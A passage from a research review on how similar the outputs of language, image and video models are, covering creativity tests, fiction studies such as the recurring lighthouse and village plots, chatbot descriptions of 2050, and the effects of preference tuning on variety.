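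Jiang and colleagues also tested reward models, whose scores drive preference tuning. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with the scores from six of these models. The scores matched human ratings less well when people rated the answers about equally good, and when raters disagreed most. If people like two answers equally but a reward model scores one higher, training will favour that one for no good reason.

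Part of this drop is statistical, because even an excellent reward model will correlate only weakly with average ratings that are nearly the same for every answer. The experiment also doesn't show whether different reward models favour the same answers, which they would have to do to make companies' assistants converge.

### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models, each from a different company. One test, the Alternate Uses Task, asks for creative uses for an object such as a fork or a hammer. The average distance between two people's lists (one minus their similarity) was 0.74, compared with 0.46 between two models' lists. Each model's answers were about as original as a person's, so a single list would not reveal the models' similarity. When the researchers kept only one-word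 answers, to remove differences in phrasing, the gap was smaller but still present (0.85 for people, 0.71 for models).

The researchers also tested whether models from different companies differ more than models from the same company. Five models from Meta's Llama family were 0.441 apart on average, and the models from different companies were 0.445 apart. On this test, a Llama user would have gained almost as much variety from another Llama model as from a competitor's. They tested only one family this way.

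*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026; third version, October 2026) put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than 20 laboratories, eight times each. It did not use embeddings. Oak made up 95% of the answers about trees. When the models could pick any English word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Models that didn't give the most common answer often agreed on another. For example, ketchup was the most common answer to a request for a condiment, and 91% of the other answers were mustard.

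For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with an older survey of people. The most popular answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, against 36% of people's first answers. The comparison is rough, because the people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who had been listing as many examples as they could. Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants is "drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution". But the models' answers varied much more on questions where no answer is an obvious stereotype. For example, honesty, the most popular virtue, made up only 23% of answers. A request about who governs in 2075 could resemble either kind of question.

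*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes are now known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so when one model was too confident that something would happen, the others usually were as well. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Models that make similar forecasts also don't necessarily write similar fiction.

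### Are the models becoming more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. It divided the releases into nine successive periods and, within each period, compared only models from different companies. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternate Uses Task, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the 100 Infinity-Chat requests.

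The second change is only about a twentieth of the starting distance, and its meaning is uncertain. Suppose two answers with the same idea are 0.2 apart on average, and two answers with different ideas are 0.4 apart. An average of 0.34 would then mean that 30% of pairs share an idea, and an average of 0.32 would mean that 40% do. But the distance could fall just as far if all the companies' models adopted a similar length and layout, even if their ideas stayed the same. In Wenger and Kenett's experiments, a differently worded prompt that led to longer answers reduced the distance between models from 0.459 to 0.427. That drop is larger than the three-year decline on Infinity-Chat, though it was measured on a different test.

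The direction of the trend is more certain than its importance. Patel and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the distance fell every time. However, every repetition used the same requests and one answer per model, so the results don't show whether other requests would produce the same trend.

In the census, Parikh tested for a trend differently, by scoring each model on how rarely other models gave its answers and checking whether newer releases from six major companies scored lower. They did, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and score (0 would mean no relationship, and −1 a perfectly steady decline). But a company's later releases can include more of its small, fast models. When Parikh compared only models in the same size tier, the correlation weakened to −0.12. If release order made no difference, a correlation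 at least that strong would still occur about 42% of the time.

The average also combines opposite trends, since GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional while several recent Claude models became less so. Patel and colleagues did not adjust for model size, so changes in the mix of large and small models might explain part of their trend too.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found that newer models generally gave more varied answers than older ones, except in the Qwen family. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, using 200 different prompts for each. To measure variety, they broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million factual claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of claims per topic.

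Every model offered less variety than a web search. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, while up to 40 pages of Google results averaged 3,110. The real gap is probably larger, because the researchers sampled the search results less completely than the models' answers. Models offered more variety when they could consult web pages, and larger models offered less than smaller ones.

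These results are compatible with the three-year trend. Wright and colleagues counted how many claims one model makes across many prompts, whereas Patel and colleagues measured how much different companies' models differ in their answers to the same prompt. Each model could make a wider variety of claims even as different models' claims came to overlap more. If the same were true of depicted futures, a person who asked one assistant in many different ways would see more futures than in 2023, but would gain less from asking a second assistant.

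### Why different companies' models agree

Companies train their models on much of the same web text, and there is good evidence that this contributes to the similarity of their ideas. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) had the base models of Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3, which had not been through post-training, complete metaphors after the opening "Sure! Happy to help." All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but their most common metaphors for nostalgia all differed. Parikh found that base models already preferred the released models' favourite answer in 56% to 68% of categories, where guessing would give 17%.

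The favourite was the most frequent word among the answers in only 14 of the 96 categories, so the models aren't just repeating the most common words. Recent web text contains a lot of writing by AI assistants, so even a base model may have learned some of its patterns from tuned models.

Developers also deliberately train on other models' text, as the makers of Olmo 3 did. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never chose "serendipity" in 199 answers, but after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the word was the model's most frequent choice, at 14%. It appears in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, and a simulated random-word tool in those examples returned it more often than any other word. Parikh points out that the link between the examples and the model's choice is only a correlation.

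Even so, it fits poorly with the conclusion of Fortier and colleagues that SFT amplifies existing preferences but can't introduce new ones. Their own results don't fully support that conclusion either, since a model did not learn to compare time to a sandwich from one example but did learn it from five to seven copies.

Models' size and ability may also affect how similar their ideas are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, in a larger dataset, between models of similar size. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. This pattern may not hold for creative ideas, but if it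 does, switching companies would add the least variety among the best assistants. Newer models tend to be larger, more accurate and more heavily tuned, so a survey can't easily separate these causes.

Similar preference data are the hardest cause to check, because companies rarely publish theirs. Training after the base model clearly can make a large difference. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model, but v3-0324 gave fairly conventional answers in the census, while v3.2 gave the third most unusual answers of the 105 models. However, the two models differ in several kinds of further training, not just preference tuning.

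Parikh tested intermediate versions of three open model families. SFT moved their answers much closer to those of other companies' models, and DPO then changed little. But SFT examples often come from tuned assistants, so one company's raters could influence another company's assistant even if the second company collected no preferences of its own.

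## Fiction studies and the societies the stories show

Unlike a one-word answer such as "oak", a story of 1,500 words almost always depicts a society, because its characters live somewhere, work at something, and want things to change or stay as they are. Fiction is therefore useful for studying the social life that models depict by default. However, most of the stories in these studies are set in the present or at no particular time, not in the future. Models may depict different societies when asked explicitly about the future.

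### One plot for 236 countries

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential American story" fifty times in January 2025. They did the same for 235 other countries and territories, for a total of 11,800 stories.

In the typical American story, a woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in a big city. A neighbour or childhood friend tells her that people are leaving, or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. Stories for other countries tend to repeat this plot with local details. In Norway, a girl meets a forest spirit who warns that people and nature are out of balance, and she rallies her village. In one story for Ghana, smartphones and the lure of the city have made young people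 forget their traditions, so the main character organises a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. Some Indian characters leave their village for an education, but many return. Titles also repeat. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles beginning "The Last Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines".

Rettberg and Wigers conclude that the model favours stability over change and tradition over growth. Under the coding scheme for depicted futures, many of these stories would get the same codes for how change happens (a community event) and who acts (one local organiser). None of the stories they describe has a plot that depends on an election, a new law or a strike.

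The stories about Israelis and Palestinians show how this plot changes a political conflict. In the Israeli stories, the opponents are masked individuals or a hotel developer, and friendship between neighbours wins hostile locals over. In one of the Palestinian stories, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals and hold vigils, and after years of worldwide protest a peace agreement lets them go home. There are exceptions, such as another Palestinian story that ends with armed soldiers returning to a peaceful festival and nothing resolved.

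The repetition is hard to doubt, but it comes from one model and one prompt wording. Someone who asks for a "Norwegian story" presumably wants it to be recognisably Norwegian, and old traditions are an easy way to make it so. The word "potential" in the prompt may matter too. The researchers added it because the model otherwise often summarised existing novels, and when they later left it out, the model usually wrote in each country's own language. They ask whether their prompt caused the similarity. They also generated 50 stories with no nationality, which could help answer this, but the article doesn't describe their plots.

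Nobody counted how many of the 11,800 stories follow the plot. Rettberg read the American, Norwegian, Israeli and Palestinian stories closely, sampled those from many other countries, and found that the content began to repeat after about ten stories per country. The most common words in the whole collection include "heart", "spirit" and "village", which fits this reading, but word counts can't show who does what in a story.

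The study also can't show that tuning produced the plot, because it has no base model for comparison. People wrote this plot long before language models did. Rettberg and Wigers cite a New York Times analysis of 424 Hallmark films, a line of sentimental American television films, in which 40% of the protagonists return to the small town where they grew up. The model may have learned the plot from such material and then applied it to countries with different traditions. In Norway's best-known folk tales, for example, the hero leaves home, wins a princess and half a kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

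### Repeated plots in other models

In Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up", a man who is lost on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. *Echoes in AI* reports an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote 100 new endings, none of which resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman says to take the second left, in 18 he says to take the second right, and in others he walks the man to the station. A bakery serves as a landmark in 16. The repeated plot carries an assumption about society, that officials help people who ask.

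To measure such repetition, the researchers cut each story at successive points and had a model write 20 new continuations from each cut. GPT-4 then judged whether the events of a later passage also occurred in those continuations. A passage scores low if its events recur often, especially in continuations that begin early in the story. On 100 sets of stories and television plot summaries, passages by people scored much higher than passages by GPT-4 or Llama 3. The two models also repeated each other's plots. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations for Llama 3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, whereas people scored more than 6 points higher than Llama 3.

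This comparison favours the human writers, because a model wrote every continuation. It shows that models rarely come up with the plots people wrote, but it doesn't show that people's plots differ from one another.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, addressed this problem by comparing human stories with each other. They took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, and two human stories for each. The two stories had appeared within 15 minutes of each other, so neither author was likely to have borrowed from the other. Ten models also wrote two stories for each prompt. The researchers then compared stories in threes to determine which of two had a narrative closer to that of the third. They used human readers for a sample of these comparisons and automatic methods for the rest.

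When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the reference, it was closer to the reference 80% to 90% of the time for most of the larger models. When the reference and one candidate were both by people, the human candidate was closer than the model's only 30.8% of the time. So a person's story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that leading models write a generic, average story, which would be closer to most people's stories than those stories are to each other.

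The percentages depend on which models are in the comparison. In a separate test with an AI judge, the human figure was 6.8% against four leading models and 50% against three small versions of Olmo 3, whose stories were unlike human ones in general.

Those three versions came from successive stages of training, so comparing them gives some evidence about tuning. After SFT, the model's stories were the least alike of any model's, at 62.6%, and they were more alike after DPO and after reinforcement learning. This fits the further drop in story variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured after SFT in the same line of models. The base model couldn't write coherent stories of the right length, so the comparison can't show what variety SFT had already removed.

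The study also provides little information about the societies in the stories, because the automatic method for its main comparison is based on abstract themes, actions and outcomes, which can be the same under different governments.

### Tidier plots and clearer morals

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what happens in the stories. The team took 10,272 published short stories, used a model to write a prompt that could have led to each one, and gave the prompts to five models. The resulting 61,608 stories average nearly 5,000 words, long enough for subplots and changes of fortune. Another model answered 304 questions about each story. These are some of the largest differences.

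| Feature of the story | Human writers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Has no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices settle the outcome | 46% | 69% |
| The conflict ends in inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |

Endings in acceptance bear most clearly on social change. If a woman in a company town makes peace with her life there, the company can go on owning the town. A story with a single plot also has less room for people whose interests conflict with the protagonist's. But these are inferences from plot structure. The features that best separated human writers from models don't include who governs, who owns things or whether the social order changes, and a character can come to accept a revolution as easily as the existing order.

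The table also exaggerates the overall contrast, because Russell and colleagues selected features that consistently distinguished human from machine writing. Editors had also approved the human stories, unlike those on Reddit. Two people mostly agreed with the automatic answers they checked, but those answers covered only 12 stories.

Unlike models that default to a cosy village, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave 88% of its stories in this study bleak and oppressive settings. That was the highest share among the five models, which all received the same prompts. Gemini also wrote the tidiest endings, so readers can't infer from a neat plot alone what kind of society a story shows.

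### Repetitive but less traditional

Stories that vary less can also be less traditional. *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) compared how people and models continued a story in which a human creates an artificial human. In one version the creator falls in love with the creation, and in the other somebody else does. Each of 250 American crowdworkers wrote one continuation in June 2019, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 40 each in March 2023.

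The models' stories were much more repetitive than the human writers' stories. Typically, a brilliant scientist in an invented city, such as "a bustling metropolis teeming with innovation", builds a humanoid, and the story ends with the moral that love has no boundaries. Only the human writers dealt with loneliness, violence or society's disapproval.

GPT-4 nevertheless gave the characters less traditional roles. Ten of its 40 stories (25%) had a same-sex relationship, compared with 7.3% of the human stories, although eight of the ten came from the version with a separate lover. The creator was a woman in 21 of GPT-4's stories but in only 10% of the human ones. GPT-4 was more varied than people on this feature, with 2.0 effective categories, compared with about 1.4 for a split of 90% men and 10% women. The descriptions still contained older stereotypes. Across both models, beauty came up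 19 times for female artificial humans and 3 times for male ones. None of the models' stories mentioned race or national culture.

Beguš assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be more egalitarian, and told Pohl, of UC Berkeley, that "the values from training data can be overridden" when developers align a model. That is plausible, and GPT-3.5's stories included no same-sex relationships. But the two models differ in more than their training on values, and the study didn't test a base model. The crowdworkers also wrote four years earlier and were not a sample of published authors, so comparing their stories with GPT-4's can't show how GPT-4 differs from human fiction in general.

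Most of the models' love stories treat the relationship with a machine as a sign of progress. This attitude to social change is nearly the reverse of what Rettberg and Wigers found in gpt-4o-mini's stories, where villagers are saved by returning to their traditions. All three models were different versions from OpenAI, but the requests probably account for much of the contrast, since the request for the village stories names a nationality and the one for the love stories names a new technology. A default society may thus be specific to a kind of request, and whether the models seem conservative or progressive would depend on which stories someone reads.

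### Tracing the lighthouse stories

Unlike these comparisons, *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) examined training data. Hamilton and Mimno first collected 20,000 stories from small models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, which makes Olmo 3. Their prompts were little more than "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. The usual occupations, such as clockmaker, baker and fisherman, suggest an idyllic pre-industrial society. Only one of the 11 words, "mayor", names a political office, and it appeared in fewer than 7% of the stories.

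Names are the easiest part of this repetition to count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, used 20 models to generate 44,782 stories in four languages under several naming methods. With ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the model were choosing from only 14 equally common names. Banning the most overused names made other names repeat instead, and the new names were less than half as likely to be ones that real people have. Better naming methods nearly eliminated the repetition, but stories whose characters have different names can still be set in the same village.

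Hamilton and Mimno then searched for the source of the 11 words. The words are rare in contemporary novels, in amateur stories on Reddit and in the web text used to pretrain Olmo 3. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in the novels. The words are most concentrated in the fiction used in Olmo 3's post-training, where 3,053 of 78,958 stories contain at least one of them.

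The search gives stronger causal evidence than an audit of finished stories, which can't show whether a lighthouse comes from novels, web pages, training examples or raters' preferences. It makes it unlikely that the models simply copy the habits of novels or the web, and it identifies documents that developers could remove. But nobody retrained Olmo 3 without those documents, so the search isn't a full causal test, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues overstate it by calling it an "end-to-end attribution". It also covers only Olmo 3, because the other three companies don't publish their training data.

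Imitation alone can't explain the result, because fewer than 4% of the stories in the post-training data contain any of the words. Something in training or sampling must make the words more frequent.

| Name | Per million words in Olmo 3's post-training fiction | Per million words in Olmo 3's own stories |
|---|---|---|
| Elara | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 53 | 893 |
| Mara | 22 | 85 |

The names rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps are much wider in the model's stories. Elara is about 5 times as common as Mara in the training fiction and 78 times as common in the output. Raising the ratios in the training fiction to a power of about 2.7 roughly reproduces the ratios in the output for all three names. The equations for preference tuning predict this kind of sharpening, but three names could fit by chance, and a low sampling temperature would have a similar effect.

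The search suggests that SFT examples contribute to the lighthouse stories at least as much as preferences do. About 70% of the matching stories are SFT examples. The search words appear in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those for DPO and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. This increase doesn't show that preference tuning rewards lighthouse stories, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, the comparisons would not train the model to write about them more.

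They suggest another explanation, which they haven't tested. Much of the fiction in the post-training data uses copyrighted characters or contains adult material. If alignment teaches a model to avoid both, a harmless lighthouse keeper may be among the safest characters left. The pre-modern village would then be a side effect of this avoidance, even if no raters preferred it.

Researchers could retrain Olmo 3 without the 3,053 stories, and separately with and without DPO. The lighthouses might disappear and the model's stories might show a wider range of societies, or another stock setting might replace the lighthouses, just as new names replaced the ones researchers banned.

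## Studies that ask models for the future in words and images

Very few researchers have directly asked a model to describe or depict the future, and those few tested finished products. Other researchers have tuned image and video models on preferences and compared the outputs before and after. These comparisons provide better evidence of what tuning causes, but they cover faces, styles and everyday activities rather than future societies.

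### Descriptions of 2050 from three chatbots

The most detailed study of depicted futures is *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050* (Lantta, 2025), a master's thesis in the study of religion at the University of Turku. Lantta collected 108 descriptions on one day in January 2025 from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3. The companies that make these models have since released much stronger ones, which may answer differently.

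Lantta began each chat with "Describe a possible future in 2050", or the same sentence with "probable" or "preferable", then asked three times for another future of the same kind. There were three such chats with each chatbot for each kind of future. The answers ran from about 200 to 800 words, and most were bulleted lists.

Lantta first opened a new chat for every description, but the futures came out "too similar to each other". Lantta thought it unfair to handicap the chatbots in this way and then call their futures homogeneous, and so asked for alternatives instead. The abandoned design was more informative about defaults, since it shows what separate users would get if they each asked once. Lantta reports the similarity as an impression, not a measurement, but the 108 descriptions probably overstate how much variety ordinary users would see. DeepSeek sometimes failed to vary its answer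 even when told to, and two of its descriptions copied the previous text.

Lantta then coded the descriptions for religion and for the "secular sacred", meaning non-religious ideas and practices that people treat as specially significant. The table shows how often each of six themes appeared.

| Theme | Possible | Probable | Preferable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital humanism (technology that serves people) | 72% | 86% | 83% | 81% |
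| Secular humanism | 58% | 50% | 83% | 64% |
| Transhumanism (telepathy, space colonies, enhanced humans) | 69% | 67% | 50% | 62% |
| Holistic spirituality (mindfulness, spiritual medicine) | 39% | 31% | 64% | 44% |
| Ecospirituality (a spiritual bond with nature) | 31% | 14% | 61% | 35% |
| Traditional culture and religion | 25% | 33% | 47% | 35% |

Even the last row overstates how often religion appeared, because it counted descriptions that mentioned only "heritage" or "tradition". Only three of the 108 descriptions mentioned religion explicitly, and none used a term specific to Christianity. Religious groups hardly ever appeared as a political or social force. Lantta points out that, according to mainstream forecasts, large populations will remain religious in the coming decades, so the chatbots left out something that will probably matter a great deal to social belonging in 2050.

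A single word in the prompt made a large difference. Ecospirituality appeared in 5 of the 36 probable futures and 22 of the 36 preferable ones, while transhumanism was more common in the probable ones. The two themes also tended to appear in different descriptions. Ecospirituality appeared in 21 of the 41 futures without transhumanism (51%), but only 17 of the 67 with it (25%). So the chatbots could describe at least two kinds of future, one more technological and one more spiritual, and the wording of the request affected which one a user was likely to get.

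Despite these differences, Lantta found that nearly all the descriptions shared an optimistic view of technology and an emphasis on cultural diversity. The great majority were hopeful, with exceptions such as a probable future from ChatGPT in which globalisation and corporate dominance make traditional cultures and languages vanish. People seem to be more pessimistic than the chatbots' descriptions. In the surveys and interviews that Lantta cites, young adults in the United States and Finland were often optimistic about their own lives but very pessimistic about the world.

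The preferable futures often described people with different values from today's, but mostly didn't explain how those values had changed. The only explanation Lantta cites is contact with extraterrestrials. Under the coding scheme for depicted futures, most of these descriptions would presumably be coded "not shown" for how change happens. A reader would learn that people in 2050 live in harmony with nature, but not which law, election or movement brought that about.

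Lantta infers that the chatbots' ideas are limited because the material was easy to sort into six themes. But the themes came partly from reading the same descriptions, so they were bound to fit fairly well. Lantta also acknowledges that only one person did the coding. And people's ideas on this subject may be no more varied than the chatbots'. Young Americans in one survey ranked religious groups as the least influential of 13 groups in the future, and Lantta thinks that the chatbots in some ways gave religion and the secular sacred a larger role than young adults do.

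The three chatbots differed in how often they mentioned traditional culture and religion, which appeared in 22 of ChatGPT's 36 descriptions, 15 of DeepSeek's and one of Gemini's. Gemini's shorter answers explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it, since transhumanism still appeared in 21 of its descriptions. Someone who switched from Gemini to ChatGPT would therefore have noticed a change, although Lantta considers the three chatbots' ideas extremely similar overall.

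Lantta's significance tests make some of these differences look more certain than they are. The test comparing possible, probable and preferable futures gives a p-value of 0.02, but it treats all 347 occurrences of the themes as independent. A single description supplied up to six of them, and each chat produced four descriptions. The largest gaps, such as 5 versus 22, are still hard to attribute to chance.

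Lantta didn't code the descriptions for who governs, owns things or works, so the thesis can't show whether the societies of 2050 were alike in those ways. It also can't show why the descriptions were similar. Lantta suspects the Western, English-language text in the chatbots' training data. This is plausible, but post-training may also have contributed, since all three chatbots had been through it and the study had no base model to compare them with.

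### Professional scenarios also fall into a few types

A chatbot that keeps producing the same few futures may be imitating the experts. Carlsen (2024), in *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development*, a brief for a United Nations forum, notes that the vast majority of scenarios about sustainable development fit a handful of types. The most widely used list has six:

- business as usual
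- economic optimism
- reformed markets
- regional competition
- regional sustainability
- global sustainable development

Carlsen, of the Stockholm Environment Institute, asks whether six types cover enough of what might happen and whether a language model could help planners put together a more varied set.

Carlsen started with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about the world up to 2100 that climate researchers use as common reference points. Scenario Diversity Analysis gives a distance for each pair of storylines, ranging from 2.2 between SSP2 and SSP4 to 5.6 between SSP1 and SSP3. Carlsen then asked ChatGPT 3.5 to compare the texts.

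ChatGPT also described SSP2 and SSP4 as similar and SSP3 as unlike the rest. It did less well on SSP5, which it paired with SSP1 because both supposedly focus on sustainable development. That reason is odd, since economic growth in SSP5 depends on fossil fuels. By the analytical method, SSP1 is slightly closer to SSP2 (3.7) than to SSP5 (3.9), and SSP5 is on average the furthest from the other storylines, narrowly ahead of SSP3. A planner who relied on ChatGPT's grouping might have dropped one of the most distinctive futures in the set as a near-duplicate.

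Carlsen considers the result relatively good for less than 15 minutes' work, and hopes that such tools will help planners find more surprising scenarios. One informal comparison of five famous storylines is weak evidence for that hope, especially since ChatGPT's training data may well have included the storylines and commentary on how they differ. ChatGPT also wrote none of the scenarios, and a model may be able to recognise that two futures differ without tending to write different ones itself.

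Carlsen's list of six types is relevant to Lantta's results. If most professional scenarios repeat a few patterns, a model trained on them could produce narrow futures even before preference tuning. Lantta makes a similar point about religion, which professional futurists have also tended to ignore.

### The schoolgirls of 2040

In Fazelpour and Magnani's informal test, the pictures of Iranian girls outside their school in 2040 showed new technology and an unchanged dress code. ChatGPT expands a short request into a detailed description before passing it to the image generator, DALL-E, and Fazelpour and Magnani print two of these expansions.

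In one, the girls' uniforms clean themselves, drones deliver books, and the hijabs have interactive displays for learning. In the other, the girls wear "modern and stylish hijabs" and carry holographic tablets. In both cases, the system had put the political features of the future into text before DALL-E drew anything, so preference tuning of the image generator can't explain the hijabs in these examples. Tuning of the language model might, but so might its training text or the instructions OpenAI gave it for expanding prompts.

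The first expansion describes "a future where tradition and innovation coexist". Lantta's chatbots also usually paired tradition with modernity or science when they mentioned it, as in ChatGPT's philosophies that "blend ancient wisdom with scientific insights". Tradition was also central to the village stories that gpt-4o-mini wrote for Rettberg and Wigers. All three examples come from OpenAI's models, so the pattern could be specific to one company. It is still revealing, because a future in which tradition and technology coexist so easily has little need for a conflict over who makes the rules.

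Fazelpour and Magnani object to the pattern across variations of the request, in which the technology changed but the political norms stayed the same. A single picture of Iranian schoolgirls in hijab in 2040 would be unremarkable, since Iranian schools require the hijab now, a forecast could sensibly assume that they still will, and some girls would wear it in any case. But the request didn't ask for the most likely future. A different one was not hard to imagine, because Iranian schoolgirls had been prominent in the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests, which opposed compulsory hijab and wider restrictions on women's rights.

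Their argument about harm starts from the premise that people seriously consider only a few of the things that could happen. Repeated exposure to a possibility makes it easier to recall, and people tend to judge what they can easily recall as more likely. If pictures of the future keep leaving out political change, such change may come to seem unattainable. People who want it could then lose hope, and would have fewer shared images to help them picture it.

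Fazelpour and Magnani call this aspirational harm, and they distinguish it from representational harm, which comes from portrayals that demean a group or leave it out. The expanded prompts don't demean the girls, who are well-equipped pupils at an excellent school. The harm would come from what the pictures never show them doing. Another of their examples is a career adviser that encourages girls by describing successful women in science, but always describes the same kind of woman, one who is resilient and thrives among men. That adviser could pass a test for gender bias and still give girls a narrow idea of success. Similarly, an audit that counted how often women appear in pictures of 2040 would miss the problem with the school pictures.

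They also argue that chatbots differ from older media because each user sees a chatbot's depictions of the future in private. When a film or an advertisement shows a narrow future, critics can discuss it in public, but nobody else sees what a chatbot shows one user.

The weakest part of the argument is the claimed effect on hope, which Fazelpour and Magnani infer from general research on memory and imagination. They did not show the pictures to any schoolgirls, and a girl who noticed that the hijab rule had survived until 2040 might become more determined to oppose it. The argument supports examining repeated omissions in depicted futures better than it supports the claim that these pictures have harmed anyone.

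### What preference tuning does to image models

Developers tune image generators much as they tune language models, with a reward model fitted to people's choices between pictures. Several teams have compared image or video generators before and after this tuning, which gives much stronger evidence about its effects than any of the studies of depicted futures.

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared versions of the image generator FLUX.1 Dev tuned by different methods on the same reward model, HPS-v2.1. They used 3,200 prompts that named particular kinds of people, styles, layouts and lighting. The table shows three of their four measures.

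| Version | Faces (lower is more varied) | Artistic styles (higher is more varied) | Light and tone (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this tuning | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align (the team's own method) | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO raised its pictures' scores on the reward model but cut the range of styles by three quarters. The prompts had asked for different styles and people, so this is mainly a loss of steerability. Users who asked for different faces got nearly identical ones. The result is weaker evidence of how much the pictures would vary if a user repeated one open request, such as "a city in 2075".

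Preference tuning clearly caused the narrowing here, but the narrowing was avoidable. SRPO produced more varied faces and styles than the starting model. When Chen and colleagues added a second score for how well the picture matched the prompt, Flow-GRPO kept a much wider range of styles (0.133 instead of 0.044). Their own method, which corrects for the reward model's biases, increased variety at least slightly on every measure, although they also designed the test.

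Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that tuning for beauty makes image generators worse at producing deliberately ugly, unsettling or sad pictures. They note that FLUX.1 Dev has probably already had some aesthetic tuning, so comparisons that start from it may miss any ability lost in that earlier tuning.

One of their tests used 30 scenes that were emotionally neutral apart from one word, and asked for a happy, sad, fearful or angry person in each. A separate program scored how well the face matched the emotion. After DanceGRPO tuning, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.27 for anger, from 0.50 to 0.33 for fear and from 0.48 to 0.36 for sadness, but rose from 0.50 to 0.61 for happiness. Another version of FLUX, tuned to follow complicated instructions, showed no such pattern, so the damage seems to depend on what the reward model scores highly.

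The researchers traced the preference for happy faces to the reward models. They edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt described anger, a reward model called HPSv3 gave the angry picture the higher score only 19% of the time. BLIP, a program that matches pictures with text and has no preference training, did so 96% of the time. HPSv3's makers had trained it only on pairs of pictures for which confidence in the raters' agreement was above 95%, which removed much of the disagreement about taste before training began.

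These results could matter for pictures of the future, because political conflict often involves anger and fear. If someone asked for a picture of workers confronting the owners of a company town in 2060, a heavily tuned generator might make the workers look pleased. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Who appears in the pictures before and after tuning

Guo and colleagues argue that the groups of people a generator shows depend mainly on its original training pictures, whereas the kind of beauty it depicts comes from tuning. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, offer a way to check the first half of that claim. They tuned one video generator separately on three reward models and prompted each version for short scenes of a person doing one of 42 activities, such as baking cookies in a cosy kitchen. A panel of three AI models then classified the gender and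 ethnicity of the person in each video.

The counts in the table come from converting the study's published scores back into numbers of videos, and the effective number of groups is calculated from those counts. The gender scores come from similar prompts that also named the person's ethnicity. A score of 0 means men and women are balanced, and a positive score means more men.

| Version | Videos showing a White person, of 420 | Ethnic groups that appear, of 7 | Effective number of groups | Gender score |
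|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 374 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| Tuned on HPSv2.0 | 364 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Tuned on HPSv2.1 | 390 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Tuned on PickScore | 371 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.37 |

For ethnicity, the figures largely support Guo and colleagues. The generator showed White people 89% of the time before this tuning and 87% to 93% of the time afterwards. Tuning mainly affected the groups that were already rare. Black and East Asian people, who together had appeared in 12 of the 420 videos, no longer appeared after tuning with two of the reward models. With PickScore, one more group appeared than before. These numbers are so small that they could easily change in another run.

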